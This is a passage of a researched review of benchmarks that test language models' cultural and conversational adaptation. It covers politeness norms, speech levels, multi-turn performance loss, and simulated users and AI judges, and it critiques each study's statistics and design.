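The researchers combined these situations with eight relationships: husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, coworkers, neighbours, friends, and strangers. For each of the 48 combinations, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a scenario, an opening line and five replies.

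In one scenario, a student who failed an important exam has since found a better way to study. A friend asks, "What changed for you after that exam?" In the proud reply, the student describes "a superior study routine" and is sure of passing every future exam. In the neutral reply, the student says the failure led to an even more effective routine. In the humble reply, the student calls the failure a reminder to work more diligently. The researchers read all 240 replies and edited about 30 that sounded unnatural.

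The researchers then recruited 24 annotators, three each from the United States, India, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria. Eight were volunteers at the researchers' university, and 16 came from Prolific. For each conversation, the annotators chose the reply that best suited the culture they had grown up in. They took 42 minutes on average, or less than a minute per conversation.

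Some of the annotators' choices fit earlier research, such as a Dutch preference for directness and a Japanese one for politeness. Indian annotators' preferences also varied with the relationship, with more gratitude preferred at work than in the family. Nigerians preferred to insist that someone accept food or a gift, whatever the relationship. But the Indian comparison rests on three people, who gave six ratings about work and nine about family, so one person with unusual habits could have produced much of the difference.

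### From three choices to an accepted range

Since no single reply is correct, the researchers number the five replies from 1 to 5 along the scale and calculate an accepted range for each conversation and country:

accepted range = mean ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If a country's opinions followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), this range would cover the middle half of them. The researchers round both ends to whole numbers, and a model scores a point if it picks any reply from the lower number to the upper one.

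Suppose the three annotators choose replies 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the range runs from 1.33 to 2.67, which rounds to 1 to 3. Three of the five replies then count as correct, and a program that picks at random has a 60% chance of getting the point.

The table applies the rule to this and other possible sets of choices. It uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of ratings. Dividing by the full number would give the same accepted replies in these cases.

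| Annotators' choices | Range before rounding | Accepted replies | Chance of a random hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1.94 to 2.72 | 2, 3 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.89 to 2.44 | 1, 2 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 0.78 to 3.89 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |

The rule can give odd results with so few annotators. When they choose 1, 1 and 3, it accepts reply 2, which nobody chose, and rejects reply 3, which one of them chose.

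### What the scores show

Havaldar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five are more than a year older than the strongest models of December 2026.

| Country | Average of the five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.2% | 56.3%, 70.8% |
| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3%, 72.9% |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2%, 60.4% |
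| China | 55.8% | 47.9%, 64.6% |
| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8%, 66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8%, 60.4% |
| South Korea | 52.1% | 47.9%, 56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8%, 54.2% |

The averages for China and South Korea differ slightly from the printed ones (55.4% and 52.9%), which don't match the models' individual scores.

The researchers conclude that models have difficulty with cultural adaptation and do best with Western norms. Both conclusions are plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for them because neither the paper nor its appendix reports what score random choices would get.

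That baseline depends on how much the annotators disagreed. If they had picked replies at random, a program that also picked at random would score a little over 50%, while one that always picked the middle reply would score 82%, because the accepted range is centred on the mean. Real annotators presumably agreed more often than that, which would lower the score for random choices. The score for the middle reply could be higher or lower than 82%, so it would be worth checking whether a model can do well just by always choosing it.

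The baseline can also differ between countries. Suppose that random choices would score 55% for the United States, where the annotators disagreed a lot, and 40% for India. The models would then be nine points above chance for both countries, even though their scores differ by 15 points. The published averages don't show whether something like this happened.

The sampling error is also large. For one model and one country, the standard error with 48 conversations is about √(0.56 × 0.44 / 48), or 7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction. Averaging over five models reduces this error less than averaging over five independent samples would, because all five models answered the same 48 questions with the same answer key. All five scored higher for the United States than for India, so the gap probably isn't due to one odd model, but it could be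 due to the particular annotators. The models' averages over all eight countries range only from 52.6% to 58.6%, which is too close to rank them.

A human score would also help. If a fourth person from India picked an accepted reply only 60% of the time, 49% would look much less bad.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that models have mastered American norms. It draws on a study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. The European Americans expressed emotions that assert the individual, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness. Six models showed the opposite pattern when asked to answer as European Americans.

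Most of these models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B. The paper's text also contradicts its table of emotions on whether anger and guilt assert the individual or connect people. If the analysis followed the table, the results need rechecking. Still, the study has about 300 people per group, compared with three in Culturally-Aware Conversations.

### The benchmark against its own demands

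The benchmark is least successful at conversational framing. The prompt describes the model as an expert in intercultural communication, names the country, describes the situation and characters, and gives the opening line and five replies. The model must answer with only a number. This is a multiple-choice question about a conversation between two other people, much like NormAd's question about Michael's plate.

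A model could choose the humble reply for a Japanese speaker and still sound boastful when it writes to a Japanese user. The opposite could also happen, since people often speak appropriately without being able to explain the rules. Researchers would have to test the same models on both tasks to find out whether models that choose appropriate replies also write them.

The prompt also supplies the relationship, which real users may leave out. Someone who asks for help with an email about a delay might not mention that the recipient is their boss, or that the boss already knows. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) describes a reply assistant that marks such details as observed, inferred or unknown and asks at most one question when the answer could change the reply. Nine Chinese speakers preferred its replies to those of two simpler systems, but three Japanese speakers showed no clear preference.

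Zhong and Hachisuka also compared which of the three systems each group liked best. The groups chose the same system in five of ten scenarios. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed at least that often about one time in five, so the study provides little evidence about how far Chinese and Japanese preferences overlap. Its more useful point is that a drafting assistant can know the culture perfectly and still lack the facts it needs.

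Havaldar and colleagues come closest to meeting their demand for stylistic sensitivity. The exam replies are about the same event, and a test that checked only the facts would probably accept all of them. But content and style aren't always separate. The husband who says nothing serious is going on tells his wife something different from the one who says he is scared. The neighbour who has only "heard" about the damage makes a weaker claim than the one who reports it. An annotator may reject such a reply for being evasive or untrue, whatever its style.

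Subjective correctness is a good idea, and the accepted range is better than a single answer, but three annotators are too few to show how opinions vary within a country. The range also relies on opinions clustering around a middle. If half of a country's people prefer bluntness and half prefer hints, the mean is a compromise that may suit neither group.

Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They kept the dataset small so that they could check all of it, and the number of available Prolific users restricted how many annotators they could recruit and which countries they could include. They also note that o3 may have introduced biases into the conversations, and that nationality and language are imperfect proxies for culture.

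### Testing style in English

The whole benchmark is in English, and the researchers give good practical reasons for this. People from many cultures use language models in English, partly because the models perform better in it. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts over many rounds to produce the conversations, and they could do this and check the results only in English.

But some kinds of style disappear in English. For example, the test can't detect a Korean reply whose verb endings are too informal, because English has no equivalent of those endings.

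Prompting a model in English to imagine another culture can also give different results from prompting it in that culture's language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested this with 600 online forum questions about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and family. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question in two ways for each of 12 languages. In one, the model answered in English "as a native speaker" of the language. In the other, it answered a translated question in the language itself, and the researchers had the answer translated into English for comparison.

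On average, the imagined native speakers used more positive and friendly words, but their advice was more direct, less formal, less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. They also favoured confrontation more often when the models had to choose a course of action. One question was about a boyfriend who answers every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's advice as an imagined Korean speaker was to tell him to take responsibility. When it worked in Korean, its suggested wording included the hope that he wouldn't take the feedback as an attack.

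GPT-4o scored the style of the advice, and translation may have changed some of it. Won and Hu also note that they didn't ask speakers of these languages which version was better. Their results show that the method matters, but they don't show that working in the local language is always more authentic.

Studies disagree about which prompt language gives better results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the models they tested matched human patterns better overall when prompts for Latin American personas were in English instead of Spanish. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on Persian manners, found the reverse. DeepSeek V3 behaved as expected in 36.6% of the scenarios in English and 68.6% in Persian, and the other four models also did better in Persian. An English-only test could therefore make a model look better or worse than it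 would in the user's own language.

### Tests in which the model writes the words

The Persian test also avoids the problem of fixed options. It covers taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people may decline an offer they intend to accept, or insist on an offer after a refusal. In one scenario, a taxi driver tells a passenger, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger is expected to insist on paying. The model writes the passenger's reply, and GPT-4 compares that reply with the expected behaviour.

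The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, met the expectation in only 34–42% of the scenarios that called for taarof. Native Persian speakers did so in 81.8%, and people with no Iranian background in 42.3%. The models did much better (76–93%) in scenarios where taarof was out of place, but a model with no knowledge of taarof would also usually be right in these, because it would respond directly.

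Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran a politeness classifier on the replies of Llama 3 8B. It rated 84.5% of them as at least somewhat polite, although only 41.7% met Persian expectations. For example, answering the driver with "That's very kind, thank you" is polite but doesn't meet those expectations. This is strong evidence that a general politeness score can't replace a cultural one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but don't apply them robustly across cultures.

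Taarof concerns what people do as well as how they phrase it, so the low scores don't all reflect a failure of style. Models also gave some right answers for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o turned down a woman's offer to pay for dinner, saying that men customarily pay, although the norm in that scenario has nothing to do with gender. The models didn't completely lack the skill, since including twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6%.

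Tenzer and colleagues tested a more common task, writing to someone on the user's behalf. They had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to their supervisors into Japanese. The emails were a request, a refusal, an objection, an apology and a thank-you. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate the translations' politeness, directness and formality were.

| Instructions to GPT-4.5 | Average rating | Form of address |
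|---|---|---|
| Translate the email | 5.52 | First name with an honorific ending |
| Write politely to a Japanese supervisor, as an experienced translator | 5.72 | Family name with an honorific ending |
| The same, with rules of Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | Honorific job title |

Both longer prompts did significantly better than the plain one, but the difference between the two longer prompts could be chance. Tenzer and colleagues credit much of the improvement to naming the reader's background. But the second prompt also asked for politeness and told the model to act as an expert, so any of these changes could have helped. The improvement was small, since even the plain translation scored 5.5 out of 7.

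The researchers expected the requests to become less direct as the instructions became more detailed, but they found no clear change. Each set of five emails had only four to six instances to classify, so they could have missed a change. Forms of address and apologies changed more visibly, and may be easier for a model to adjust than the way it makes a request.

None of this shows how an assistant should speak to its own user. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports that a friendly style can improve how people rate a chatbot's communication, but its experiment did not compare cultures. In the health benchmark of Varadarajan and colleagues, some Afghan personas expect a greeting and some warmth before a conversation turns to medical matters. A test could easily check whether a reply begins that way, but it would also need to check whether the greeting still appears when a user is in a hurry.

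*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean car assistants, is the most precise test of replies addressed to the user. Eleven models were told to answer drivers in one of three speech levels: casual, everyday polite or formal polite. A reply failed if even one sentence used the wrong level.

| Model | Casual | Everyday polite | Formal polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 82% |
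| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 20% | 73% |
| Average of all 11 | 87% | 55% | 66% |

Models often confused the two polite levels, and so did AI judges. Used alone as a judge, GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on only 48% of the formal replies, but agreement rose to 100% when software first checked the verb endings. Testers can therefore measure this part of style quite objectively, without asking anyone whether a reply feels polite.

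Even so, Jeong and colleagues tested whether a model can keep to a speech level that someone else has chosen. A model with a perfect score could still pick the wrong level for a user who hasn't specified one. Copying the user's level can also be wrong, as the Korean forum post about ChatGPT showed.

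## Tests that run over several turns

A test that stops after the first reply can't show whether a model keeps following a user's correction. The Korean user who disliked ChatGPT's informal tone could have asked it to go back to polite speech. If it had done so for the rest of the conversation, the user would have had only one slightly awkward reply to put up with. But the user would probably have been more annoyed than before if it had slipped back into informal speech two messages later.

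### What changes after the first reply

The wedding question from Egypt could have continued too. Suppose the model gives American prices and the user answers, "I'm in Cairo." That supplies the missing fact, so the model can correct its mistake by starting again with Egyptian prices. A worse reply would convert the dollar amounts into Egyptian pounds, which would make the answer look local but keep the American assumptions from the first guess, such as which family pays for what.

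The model's reply also affects what the user says next. A user who gets a list of costs may ask about wedding halls, whereas one who is asked how many guests are coming will probably answer the question. Two models that start with the same request can therefore be in quite different conversations by the third message. This makes the models hard to compare, because no answer key written in advance can cover every path.

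### Tasks revealed a piece at a time

The best-known evidence on longer conversations comes from tasks unrelated to culture. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions from existing tests in six areas, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. They split each instruction into pieces that together held the same information. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks only how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repair cost and the increase in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

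The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models did 39% worse when the information came in pieces than when it came all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on the mathematics problems. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, since a model could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for its best one.

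Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only about 16% worse in the split version, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

In the failed conversations, models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then built on their guesses. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Warning the models that the request might be incomplete and take several turns raised scores by only about 1%. Having the user repeat all the earlier parts of the request with each new one helped more, but few people would want to talk like that.

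The tasks were all in English and had answers that software could check, so the 39% figure is weak evidence about wedding speeches. The pattern is still a concern for cultural adaptation, because people often mention their background late. A user might not say until the fourth message that the bride's family is Korean, after the model has drafted a speech with several jokes about her parents.

### Results for newer models

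Newer models lose somewhat less. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. When the information came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and between 0.193 and 0.224 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a ranking based on single messages doesn't necessarily carry over to conversations.

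Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a small gain next to the average loss of about 0.19. The effect varied a lot by task. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required commands to other software but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, probably because an earlier draft of a program is useful.

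About half of the conversations that had ended in a wrong answer ended in a right one after this change. Some of these would have improved anyway, since models can give different results when they repeat the same task. Still, the experiment is good evidence that early replies can affect later ones, for better or worse.

Several other studies from 2026 help to show when the loss occurs.

- In *CypherTurn* (2026), each question to a database builds on the answer to the one before. Claude Opus 4.7 got 64.7% right when it had a corrected history of the conversation and 40.2% when it relied on its own. In the second condition it also had to discover how the database was organised and ration its actions, so its earlier errors explain only part of the drop.
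- *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to about 30% when users change their request midway.
- In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, but at least people really asked them.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that looking up documents doesn't remove the problem, though at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

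Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users say and what models take them to mean, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. It proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely eliminated the loss in five models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned to wait until they had enough information, then answer as they would have answered a complete request. This suggests that the loss comes more from learned behavior than from a fixed limit on what models can do.

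If the mismatch explanation is right, cultural differences could make the loss worse, because people from different places leave different things unsaid. This is a guess until someone runs the experiment with users or instructions from several cultures.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest models of December 2026. They probably lose less than the models above, but even the good models of early 2026 had room to improve. In March 2026, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on MultiChallenge, the lab's test of multi-turn conversation. It scored 65.67, just ahead of GPT-5.1 Thinking.

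Evidence from other languages is more encouraging for the leading models. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, a player describes a word without using certain other words, and in another, two players negotiate how to divide items. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 out of 100 in English and 92.0 in Maltese, a language with little text online. GLM-5.2, the best open model, fell from 65.6 in English to 45.4 in Maltese. Across all models, scores in the median language other than English were 10% lower than in English, and the games cost 31% more to run.

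Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower in Spanish (70.0) than in Maltese (75.6), which suggests that differences in the translated games affected some scores. More importantly, each model played against itself, so both players had the same habits of speech. The games can therefore show that a model handles several turns of Maltese, but not how well it would handle a Maltese user.

### A colleague who provokes conflict

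*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) puts a cultural problem inside the conversation. Its 3,060 scenarios cover 60 countries and draw on customs from the Cultural Atlas, which NormAd also used, and values from the World Values Survey. The values come from survey statements that more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed with.

In one scenario, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco are planning their work on an urgent project they share with Mary, who is Dutch and isn't present. The model under test plays Sasha and has to agree on a schedule with Jim. A second model plays Jim, whom the researchers call the antagonist. Only Jim's instructions mention that 27 April is King's Day, a national holiday in the Netherlands, and that Dutch people greatly value leisure time. The conversation then follows three steps.

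1. Jim suggests working overtime from 25 to 28 April. The model gets a point for awareness if it notices the problem without help.
2. Jim asks whether everyone would be comfortable with that. The model gets a point for knowledge if it correctly names the holiday.
3. Jim proposes that Mary work on 27 April even though it is a holiday. The model gets a point for recognising how much the Dutch value leisure, and up to three points for its behaviour. One model suggested 28 April instead and got full marks.

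Wu and colleagues tested 14 models, none of them recent. The table gives five of the results, with an AI judge's percentage scores for awareness, customs and values.

| Model | Awareness | Knowledge of customs | Knowledge of values | Behaviour (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 58.1% | 44.7% | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 52.8% | 41.5% | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 60.7% | 31.3% | 1.98 |
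| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 49.8% | 36.6% | 1.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 20.2% | 24.0% | 1.87 |

The researchers conclude that there is a significant gap between the cultural knowledge models store and their ability to use it. GPT-4o, for example, knew the most about customs but often went along with a bad suggestion until Jim questioned it. In one scenario, it agreed with Jim's suggestion to buy lilies for a Japanese friend, and mentioned their association with funerals only when he asked whether they were a good choice. A real user could easily suggest lilies in good faith and never ask that question.

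GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B show the opposite pattern, scoring higher on awareness than on knowledge. A model can raise the right objection for the wrong reason. In an example from Wu and colleagues, models that didn't know what chrysanthemums mean in the Netherlands still avoided them because they are associated with death in China.

The behaviour scores are weaker evidence of a gap, because they cover different facts from the customs scores. In another scenario, the custom is that purple orchids mean mourning in Brazil, while the behaviour score depends on what Czechs think about science and religion. A model that knows the Brazilian custom but mishandles the Czech views hasn't failed to apply its knowledge of that custom.

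The paper also defines the behaviour scores in two incompatible ways. In the main text, a model gets one point if it reaches its goal but ignores other people's norms, whereas the AI judge's instructions give one point to a model that respects the value but doesn't fully reach its goal. The difference matters because each model scored exactly one point in between 42% and 67% of its conversations. GPT-4.1, for example, respected the norms in 58% of its conversations under the first definition and in more than 99% under the second. The judge presumably applied the definition in its instructions, which would mean that the models' main weakness was failing to fully reach their goals.

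It is also unclear whether a model should always respect the value. The survey statements include not wanting neighbours who have AIDS, and a model gets full marks for behaviour only if it shows "full alignment with the Cultural Value".

The antagonist makes the results harder to apply to ordinary use. The researchers instructed it to mention things that might cause conflict, ask about them afterwards and explain the custom if the model still hadn't identified a problem. Most users don't deliberately test the model this way, so the scores don't show how often ordinary conversations would go wrong. The antagonist could make failures more or less common than in ordinary use. A confident colleague makes it easy to agree to a bad idea, but a question such as "Are you sure everyone is comfortable with that?" is also a strong hint.

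The role is another problem. The researchers told the model to act like Sasha, a 25-year-old Moroccan programmer, and many Moroccan programmers have never heard of King's Day. A model that played her convincingly might score lower than one that ignored the role and drew on everything it knew.

### A user who wants help

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to how people use chatbots. A simulated user asks for practical help, and the model under test answers as an assistant. *CultureConverse* covers ten countries in East and Southeast Asia and builds each conversation in five stages.

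1. The seed combines a persona with a situation. The 348 personas come from 58 identities, such as Chinese Taoists or Buddhists in Malaysia, each with three age groups and two genders. There are 420 situations, on subjects such as food, money, housing, health and ritual. Half of the seeds are standard requests, a quarter add friction between cultures, and a quarter contain a taboo or safety trap.
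2. The blueprint fills in the details. Software searches about 181,000 Wikipedia passages and 962 descriptions of taboos for relevant material. The result includes the user's first message, private information about the user, and a hidden list of taboos and signs of success or failure.
3. The turn plan divides the user's needs into three to five phases, so that the user doesn't reveal everything at once.
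4. In the simulation, GPT-5 mini plays the user. After each reply, it checks whether the model has met the goal of the current phase, and then either moves on or keeps trying, up to a limit.
5. For the scoring, GPT-5 mini reads the whole conversation and rates the assistant's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5. It also records whether the conversation was "clean", meaning that the assistant avoided every hidden taboo and safety problem.

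What each participant sees is central to the design.

| Participant | Conversation | User's identity | Goals of the turn plan | Taboos and signs of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simulated user | Yes | Yes | Current phase | Unclear |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | All phases | Yes |

The "unclear" reflects a contradiction in the paper about whether the simulated user can see the list of taboos. According to the table of roles, it cannot, but according to the introduction and the description of the experiment, it can. A simulated user with access to the list may give hints that a real person would not think of.

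### The Malaysian wedding

One conversation, which the paper prints in shortened form, is about a wedding in Malaysia. The user is a Chinese father aged 35 to 54 who is meeting a hotel's banquet manager. He wants a quiet space for a morning tea ceremony, in which the couple serve tea to their elders, and he is worried about extra fees. The hidden list includes warnings against burning incense or using open flames at an indoor hotel banquet, and against holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. To succeed, the assistant should produce a short checklist and advise the father to get the permitted ritual items in writing. Failing to notice that the ritual might conflict with the hotel's safety rules counts against it.

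The father first asks what he should get in writing, and the assistant gives him a checklist. He adds that the elders will be there from 7 to 10 a.m. and that he is bringing ritual items, and asks for a short contract clause. The assistant drafts one that permits the items. In his third message, he tells the assistant "you missed fire safety for incense" and asks how to raise the subject with the manager and the elders. The assistant gives him short scripts. Finally, he asks whether to walk out or complain to the general manager, and the assistant recommends complaining first.

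This conversation has several features that a static benchmark lacks. The father reveals his needs gradually, the assistant overlooks something, and the two of them fix the mistake. The assistant also has to help with a negotiation, which requires more than knowing that Malaysian Chinese weddings include a tea ceremony.

But the father had to raise the most important cultural issue himself. The assistant drafted a clause about ritual items without asking what they were, and addressed the fire risk only after he mentioned it. The judge still gave it 5 for helpfulness and 4 each for honesty and harmlessness. A father who hadn't thought of the fire rules might have signed the clause and learned about them on the morning of the wedding. The scores would be more informative if they recorded who first noticed each problem.

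Much of the advice, such as getting the hotel's terms in writing, would suit a wedding anywhere. The hidden safety problems in this case include bribery and false information about the event, which an assistant could avoid without knowing anything about Malaysia.

### What the models scored

Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on the same 14,610 conversation plans, half in English and half in a local language. The overall score in the table is the average of the scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

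| Model | Helpfulness | Overall | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.80 | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.58 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.38 | 3.80 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.45 | 3.74 | 81.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.47 | 3.67 | 79.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.77 | 3.40 | 80.1% |
| Mistral Small | 3.23 | 3.25 | 68.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 81.2% |

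GPT-5 mini came first in a test in which it also played the user and marked the replies, so its lead over GPT-5.4 is somewhat doubtful. The larger differences between models are more believable. On average, almost a fifth of the conversations contained at least one problem from the hidden list, but these problems include ordinary safety failures as well as cultural taboos. Llama 4 Maverick was the least helpful of the 18 models, yet its share of conversations with no listed problems was nearly average. An assistant that offers little advice has few chances to break a taboo. Similarly, in the test by Varadarajan and colleagues, bland replies suited the personas who rejected health norms.

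Social friction lowered every model's overall score, but only by 0.04 to 0.08 points. The researchers take this as confirmation that the conversations with traps are harder. The drop across all models supports that, but it is tiny compared with the gap of more than a full point between the best and worst models. The models may have handled the friction well, the traps may have been too easy to avoid, or a five-point scale may be too coarse to register a single tactless remark in a long and otherwise useful reply.

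GPT-5 mini's scores varied by 0.165 points across identities, and were lower for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia. Tan and colleagues describe this as a significant bias, but small samples could produce much of the spread. Each of the 58 identities has about 250 conversations. If individual scores had a standard deviation of half a point, each identity's average would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.145 by chance alone. The result is still worth following up because the low scores were for minorities, and the evidence of bias would be much stronger if the same groups also scored lowest with other models. The difference between men and women was only 0.011.

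Language had a larger effect on some models' scores. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in the local languages than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower.

### Training on the conversations

Tan and colleagues also used the system to produce training data, showing the assistant the hidden information so that it would give better advice. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and SEA-LION v4 8B (a model for Southeast Asian languages), on 27,860 conversations that had received perfect scores.

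| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | SEA-LION v4 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score in English | 3.03 → 3.10 | 2.83 → 2.88 |
| Overall score in local languages | 2.46 → 2.55 | 2.76 → 2.79 |
| Accuracy on seven multiple-choice cultural tests | 56.12% → 57.00% | 48.78% → 49.30% |

The gains on the multiple-choice tests were 0.88 and 0.52 percentage points. The researchers call the gains modest and treat them as proof that the method is feasible, which seems right. Llama became more helpful in English (+0.36) but slightly less honest (−0.11), so it may have learned more about giving fuller answers than about culture. Training a third copy on ordinary conversations of the same length and quality would help separate the two effects.

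Before training, Llama was seven points ahead of SEA-LION on the static multiple-choice tests and 0.20 points ahead in English conversations, but 0.30 points behind in conversations in local languages. Someone who chose between them by their multiple-choice scores would have picked the worse assistant for a user who writes in Thai or Tagalog, at least according to this judge. Two small models can't establish a general rule, but the same comparison across all 18 models would help test whether static scores predict how well models do in conversation.

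### Two other designs

Tan and colleagues name two other projects as the closest to theirs. LiveCultureBench (2026) places language model agents in a changing simulated society, so it tests how they behave around others more than how they help someone. SEADialogues (2025) collects multi-turn, persona-based conversations in Southeast Asian languages. A finished conversation can show a model what people might talk about, but not how the user would have reacted to a different reply.

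### What the simulated conversations leave out

All these tests give the conversation a clear purpose and an end. Real users give up in frustration, change the subject or discover halfway through that they wanted something else. Laban and colleagues think their simulation probably underestimates the problem because their simulated user always supplied every necessary detail by the last message. In *CultureConverse*, the user works through three to five planned phases. Real conversations often run longer, as in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's logs.

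Each *CultureConverse* conversation also takes place in a single language, although some of Cohere's respondents complained about what happens when they mix two languages. The researchers assign the local language by country, so a Tamil Hindu persona in Malaysia may not use Tamil. *SocialCC* is entirely in English.

The tests also capture little of how users differ in responding to a bad answer. The Malaysian father told the assistant what it had missed. Someone who thinks it rude to contradict an adviser, or who assumes the computer is right, might have thanked it and left. Some of the Afghan personas in the health benchmark hesitate to ask questions out of deference. For users like them, a model's ability to correct its mistakes is of little use unless the model asks whether it has made any.

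## Simulated users and AI judges in place of people

Running 18 assistants through the 14,610 conversation plans in *CultureConverse* produces about 263,000 conversations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) allowed people 35 to 40 minutes for four short chats with a customer-service assistant. At that pace, people would need about 41,000 hours to hold the *CultureConverse* conversations. At 20 Singapore dollars an hour, the rate Tan and colleagues give for annotators in Singapore, this would cost about 820,000 Singapore dollars, not including scoring the replies. This helps explain why researchers use language models as both users and judges, but doing so can change the results.

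### Real and simulated customers

The best comparisons of real and simulated users come from τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. The user receives a written task, such as exchanging a keyboard. The assistant must find the order, follow the shop's rules and make the right change, and software checks the result. Researchers can replace the simulated user with a person and keep everything else the same.

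Seshadri and colleagues did this in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs, which gave 18 tasks with an average success rate of 50%. Each participant did four of these tasks, again with GPT-4o as the assistant.

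To compare people with the simulation, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

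| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation's average success rate of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The gap between the dialects was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. With about 160 conversations per group, each success rate has a standard error of around four points, so the study is too small to show whether the simulation is any less accurate for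 Kenyans than for Indians.

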